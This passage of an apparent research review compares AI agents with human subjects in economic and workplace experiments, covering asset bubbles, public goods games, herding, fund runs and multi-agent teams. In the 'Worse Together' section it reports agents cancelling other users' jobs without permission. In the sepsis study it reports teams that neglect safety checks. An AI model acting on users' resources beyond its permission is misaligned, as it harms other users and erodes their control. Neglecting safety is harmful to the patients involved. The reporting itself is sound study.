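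The AI studies use a share of the third kind. To price it, traders have to weigh dividends against interest, even though its value is constant. Luengo and colleagues class it as the most complex of the three, and people also priced it worst. The contrast between rational agents and irrational people therefore comes from a market in which people do especially badly, and might be smaller in markets for the other two kinds of share.

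Averages also understate how well some human groups do. In the markets with interest and chat, average mispricing was 59 percent, but the median was 29 percent because a few large bubbles raised the average. An AI market that stays near the correct price is closer to the best human markets than to the average one.

### Which people?

Most participants are students who have never traded in such a market before, and experience can change the result. FORRT's *Thar She Blows*, an entry in a catalog of replications, quotes Huber and colleagues' finding of "substantially reduced over- and mispricing in a second market repetition." But *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018) found that bubbles persisted among experienced participants, both when they traded and when they only forecast prices. Financial professionals do better than students, but Weitzel and colleagues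 (2020) found that professionals also produce bubbles when a market holds a lot of cash.

It isn't obvious whether an AI agent should be compared with novice or experienced human participants. The agent's prompt contains no record of earlier markets, but its model's training data may include descriptions of hundreds of them. Comparing the agent only with first-time students probably overstates how much it differs from people.

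Differences between societies are just as large. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the standard four-player public goods game for ten rounds with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. In one version, members could pay one token to remove three from another member. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
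|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The main reason for the difference between cities seems to be antisocial punishment, Herrmann and colleagues' term for punishing members who gave as much as the punisher or more. Some of it looked like revenge by people punished in the previous round. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

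How unusual some AI results look therefore depends on which people they are compared with. Teo's Qwen 2.5 agents, which punished contributors, seem very strange compared with students in Boston but less so compared with students in Muscat. An agent that always gives 10 tokens gives twice as much as the average student in Melbourne but less than the average student in Copenhagen.

Some AI results still fall outside the human range. Punishment lowered final contributions by up to 10.6 tokens in Bin Tareaf's AI groups, whereas the largest drop in average contributions in any of the 16 cities was 0.7. Without punishment, human contributions declined over time almost everywhere, so an AI group whose contributions never decline is unusual by nearly any human standard. Human results vary, and the direction of an effect is often a better basis for comparison than its level.

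### Three standards that conflict

A researcher can ask whether AI agents behave like people, whether they do what theory predicts, or whether the group ends up with a good outcome. The same result can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| Result | Like people? | As theory predicts? | Good for the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traders in a double auction | No, their prices don't improve with repetition | No, their prices stay scattered | Yes, they realize at least 97% of the gains |
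| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Henning and colleagues' asset market | No, it produces no bubble | Yes, the price stays close to 14 | Yes, nobody overpays by much |
| Qwen3-32B in the public goods game | Partly, people also end low but start much higher | Yes, it ends at zero | No, each agent ends with 20 tokens instead of 32 |
| Qwen3-8B in the public goods game | No, it never gives less | No, it gives everything | Yes, each agent earns 32 tokens |

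Even "good for the group" needs a definition. In a double auction it can mean the total gains from trade, but this ignores how buyers and sellers divide them. In an asset market the total is almost useless as a measure, because a group that trades at 30 ends up as rich as one that trades at 14. A bubble does harm because people who buy late lose money to people who sell early, and because the price is no longer a guide to what the share is worth.

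Theory is no more neutral a standard than human results, because its prediction for a public goods game depends on whether the agents are meant to maximize their own earnings or the group's. The researcher therefore has to state an agent's goal before judging it against theory.

### When the human benchmark is useful

Human results show what an institution can achieve. People reach equilibrium in double auctions with similar rules, so when AI agents don't, the explanation is more likely to lie in the agents, or in changes made to the rules for them, such as the cap on turns, than in the double auction itself.

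Comparing AI agents with people can also reveal differences that a comparison with theory would miss. If theory predicts contributions of zero, a human group whose contributions fall from 10 tokens to 3 and an AI group that stays at 10 both contradict it. Only the comparison with the human group shows that the AI agents aren't responding to one another in the usual way, which might matter if one of them began to free-ride.

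But likeness to people is a poor goal for evaluating agents. If confusion causes part of the bubble in human markets, a model that avoids it may have read the instructions more carefully, and no bank would want to train that ability away. The standard is also easy to manipulate, even unintentionally, through the choice of human participants. A model whose contributions don't respond to punishment will look defective if a researcher compares it with people in Boston, but normal if the comparison is with people in Athens.

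Similarity to human results is the right standard when agents stand in for people. The comparison should be with a particular population, such as first-time student traders in one country, because an agent that reproduces results from Boston is not yet a substitute for people in Istanbul. It should cover the spread between groups as well as the average.

Agreement with theory is more useful than agreement with human results for someone who wants to know whether an agent can pursue a goal competently. A bank can check whether its trading agent buys below 14 and sells above it, regardless of what students would do. This check is incomplete when other traders are chasing a trend, because the most profitable action then depends on what they will do next.

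Anyone deciding whether to let many agents share a market or a common resource should look first at the group's outcome and set a requirement for it in advance, such as 95 percent of the possible gains from trade or contributions that don't collapse when one member free-rides. Human results from several populations can show whether the requirement is realistic, but they shouldn't lower it. If people realize only 80 percent of the gains in a market where a simple program realizes 97 percent, an AI group that matches the people still misses gains the program would have captured.

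## Do the results predict how AI agents behave outside the laboratory?

Banks and regulators that read about AI traders in a laboratory market want to know what such agents will do in a real one. The two markets differ in almost everything, including the instructions, the other participants and the stakes. Even a change as small as describing the same game differently makes a model's behavior harder to predict.

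### The same game in different words

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) studied seven one-off decisions, including a public goods game, the ultimatum game and a choice between lotteries. They wrote 40 descriptions of each decision, with different stories but the same choices and payoffs. They then varied the payoffs and recorded the answers of Gemma-3-12B, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

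From the answers to some of the descriptions, they estimated a formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs alone. They applied it to a description they had held back, and compared it with a formula estimated from that description's own answers. If a model responds only to the payoffs, the two formulas should make the same predictions. The loss from using the borrowed formula is

TV = max |E₁(f) − E₂(f)|,

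where f is any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the predicted and actual choices, and E₁ and E₂ are its averages under the two formulas. A loss of 0.3 means that switching formulas can change the average of such a score by up to 0.3.

The average loss was 0.349. It was only 0.052 for lotteries, but 0.464 for the public goods game and about 0.5 for the three games about sharing and trust. Stories seem to matter most where they can suggest fairness or cooperation.

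These figures are worst cases, and they don't show how far off the predictions were. The calculation sorts predictions into intervals, so 10.2 and 10.8 tokens can count as entirely different. In another check, a formula that also took into account which description a model had read explained only 3 to 8 percentage points more of the variation, averaged over the games. The description clearly matters, but perhaps less than the figure of 0.464 suggests.

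DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had losses of 0.05 to 0.13, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on lotteries and two strategic games. It is unclear whether reasoning also makes cooperation more predictable. Asking the other models to reason before answering reduced the loss by 13.5 percent in the public goods game but increased it by 21 percent in the ultimatum game.

These results all concern single decisions in one game at a time. Predicting how a group of agents will behave in a different task needs further assumptions, as two studies by central-bank researchers show.

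### Herding and financial stability

The Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or pass. A share is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. After each trade, a formula adjusts the price. Traders herd if they follow the earlier trades regardless of their own signal.

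Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged their results. In a version where herding is never profitable, the agents followed their own signals in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. In a version where the price adjusts too slowly and herding is sometimes profitable, the agents followed their own signals in 97 percent of decisions and the professionals in 51 percent. The agents never herded in that version, although herding would have been the best choice in 37 percent of decisions.

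Following one's own signal can lose money, although Hansen and Lee call it rational. In a third version of the experiment, the price stays at 50. Suppose two traders have bought and the next one gets a bad signal. If the first two had good signals, the bad signal cancels one of them and the share is worth 70 on average, so the trader should buy. An agent that considers only its own signal values the share at 30 and sells. The agents followed their own signals in more than 99 percent of these decisions.

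The agents herded much more often when they were told in the prompt that herding was optimal. In the slow-price version, they herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding, though they call such implications speculative. Their suggestion assumes that firms will use the models with little modification. But a firm would earn more if it told its agents when to herd, and Hansen and Lee expect firms to tune their agents for profit.

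It also assumes that agents in a real market will have different information. The experiment draws each trader's signal separately, so traders who follow their own signals often disagree. Agents that run on a few similar models and read the same news could all sell at once without copying each other. Hansen and Lee leave this danger to other research. Traders also can't resell a share, so the experiment can't produce the speculative bubbles that the asset market experiments test for.

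When red signaled good news and green signaled bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved as before.

### A run on an investment fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank, studied investors who can withdraw from a mutual fund early. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors choose whether to redeem their share for 1 or stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

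2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets in a hurry. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Redeeming is always better below θ = 0.5 and staying is always better above 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

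Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning programs, which trained for 500,000 rounds, with DeepSeek R1 agents, which read a description and decided once. Both followed the theory when one choice was clearly better. In the middle range, where neither choice was clearly better, the Q-learning programs all switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56. The DeepSeek agents had identical prompts but made different assumptions about the other agents, so some redeemed and others stayed.

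The researchers then made the return a gamble with the same average, in which the fund paid in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing. This barely affected the DeepSeek agents. The Q-learning programs now redeemed until θ reached about 0.85, although staying was better on average from 0.77 upward, whatever the others did. Each default lowered a program's estimate of what staying was worth, and the programs rarely corrected that estimate because they tried alternatives less and less often.

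Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators find out which types of AI are used by investors, and that markets have safeguards, such as trading halts, that work with any type. These recommendations depend only on the finding that different types of AI can behave differently enough to matter, so they would still make sense if the result were reversed in a real fund.

A forecast that language-model investors won't overreact to defaults would be much riskier. The Q-learning programs went through many defaults, while each DeepSeek agent decided without any record of past losses. An agent with such a record might become wary too, so the difference may come from experience as well as from the type of AI. The prompt's description of the situation also mattered, since the DeepSeek agents redeemed less often when it didn't mention a fund.

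In another version, each agent received its own imprecise estimate of θ, and the DeepSeek agents behaved almost exactly as theory predicts. But their reasoning used the textbook theory of such games, which they may have recognized from their training data. The prompt also stated the exact size and distribution of everyone's errors, which real investors aren't told.

### Teams that leave safety to someone else

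Tests built on realistic work need fewer assumptions of this kind. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either one agent or a team of nine write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

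With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So even a realistic test of a model's teamwork didn't predict how large the gap would be in another task.

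Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to others. A manager had split the work among eight coders, and the teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, found fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix those they found. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the analysis allowed for these three behaviors. In the news task, the same behaviors explained much less of the gap.

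That analysis may overstate the role of responsibility. Another model identified the behaviors from the transcripts, and its input included how well each program had performed. This could have influenced its findings even though it had to quote evidence. The interventions provide better evidence. Putting one coder in charge of the whole program's safety raised the teams' average score by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help.

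### One agent for each user

The members of those teams shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. In one of the paper's four simulated workplaces, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result.

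| Who manages the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT and Qwen agents also canceled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 agents never did. Although this was rude to the other users, runs in which it happened usually scored higher.

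In a second workplace, agents arrange a shared meal or trip, and one user has a special request. A single agent acting for everyone honored the request about twice as often as a team did. The agent that placed the team's order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule.

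In a third scenario, four agents each want to add a correction to a piece of software before a deadline, but there is only time for some of the corrections. Teams of Opus 5 agents delivered 81 percent of the achievable value, compared with 92 percent for a single agent. When the researchers told every agent which corrections mattered most and appointed a leader who dropped the least important one, the team reached 97 percent. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the leader, as long as they knew the order of importance. Apparently the agents had been willing to drop their own corrections but, without that ranking, hadn't worked out who should do so.

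### What a public goods game would have missed

Unwillingness to give something up for the group, which a public goods game can detect, was at most a small part of what went wrong in these workplaces:

| Failure | Would a public goods game reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks the whole program | No, because the team shares one goal and nobody profits from holding back |
| Most agents in a large team never act | No, because the program asks every agent for a choice in every round |
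| An agent orders before it receives a message | No, because the program shows each agent everything before it chooses |
| Agents cancel other users' jobs | Partly, if the game lets members harm one another |
| Agents don't put the most valuable work first | Partly, because it tests whether agents give way but not whether they know who should |

An agent that stays idle in the shared-budget workplace isn't free riding either, because it leaves its own user's jobs undone, whereas a free rider in a public goods game earns more than the other players. A model could contribute all 20 tokens in every round of that game and still fail in all five ways.

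Another laboratory game comes closer to diffusion of responsibility. In the volunteer's dilemma, every member gains b if at least one of them pays a cost c. If everyone volunteers with the same probability and is indifferent between volunteering and waiting, the chance that nobody does it is

(c / b)ⁿ⁄⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾,

where n is the number of members. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, this is 1 percent for two members and 7.5 percent for nine. An experiment with AI agents could test whether larger groups fail more often. But its instructions would tell the agents that somebody has to act, while many of the sepsis teams never discovered that there was a problem.

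### A marketplace with search and conversation

Markets outside the laboratory also require skills that a double auction leaves out. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses such as restaurants. The shopping agents have to search for sellers, ask what they offer, compare proposals and pay.

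The leading models of the time came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when search results were ideal. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favored the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

A double auction can't reveal this bias, because all units of the good are identical and the best offer is the one with the best price. A model that traded perfectly there could still send its user to the fastest restaurant instead of the best one. The marketplace is more realistic in this respect, but its customers and businesses are invented, so it doesn't show how agents behave with real ones.

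### Is realism the point?

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general objection that many systems described as groups of language-model agents lack the autonomy, social interaction and structured environments that the term implies. According to the paper, the programmer often scripts the cooperation, the environment consists of text designed for language models, and the agents act in a fixed sequence.

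This criticism concerns language-model systems in general, but its point about timing applies to most experiments in this field. When a program calls each agent in turn, an agent cannot stay idle or act before a message arrives. Paliskara and colleagues found both problems when agents could act at different times, so turn-taking can hide important failures.

The usual reply is that an economics experiment is meant to isolate one mechanism by removing most of the world's complications, not to copy the world. Hansen and Lee say they aren't modeling a realistic market, and Anand and colleagues say their design isolates the main economic forces. In a real market, an observer who sees many investors sell at once can't easily tell whether they copied one another or had received the same bad news. In the herding experiment, the researchers can tell because they know every trader's signal.

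This is a good defense of the experiments, but it also limits what we can conclude from them. They can show that a model does not use the information in other people's trades, and perhaps why. Predicting fewer bubbles also requires knowing that the model will do the same with other instructions and that nothing else in the market matters more. Only field evidence can settle those questions, as with Smith's experiments on people.

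### The missing study

None of the studies discussed here recorded agents' laboratory scores and then checked whether they predicted the same agents' behavior in deployment. To test this, researchers could run 20 agents with different models or instructions through the classic experiments and publish a prediction for each. For example, they might predict that agents that give generously in a public goods game will give way when another user's work is more urgent, and that agents that punish contributors will cancel other people's jobs more often.

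A company could then randomly assign the agents to teams that share a real computing budget, with people able to step in. It would record who gave way, who interfered and how much of the budget went unused. The agents would have to keep the same model version and instructions throughout. Otherwise, a prediction might fail only because the agents had been updated.

The number of agents matters as much as the number of runs. To be statistically significant, the correlation between laboratory scores and later conduct would have to exceed 0.88 with five agents, but only 0.44 with 20. Laboratory scores should also predict later conduct better than a general capability test does, since a more capable model may do well both in the laboratory and outside it for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

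Researchers could start with a simulated workplace, which would take fewer resources to study than a real company. Fifty runs of a four-agent public goods game take 2,000 short model calls, while running Paliskara and colleagues' 74 benchmark scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). If results in the game predicted which models do well in the simulated workplace, researchers could use the game to decide which models to test in the simulation. If they didn't, there would be little reason to expect them to predict how models behave in a real company.
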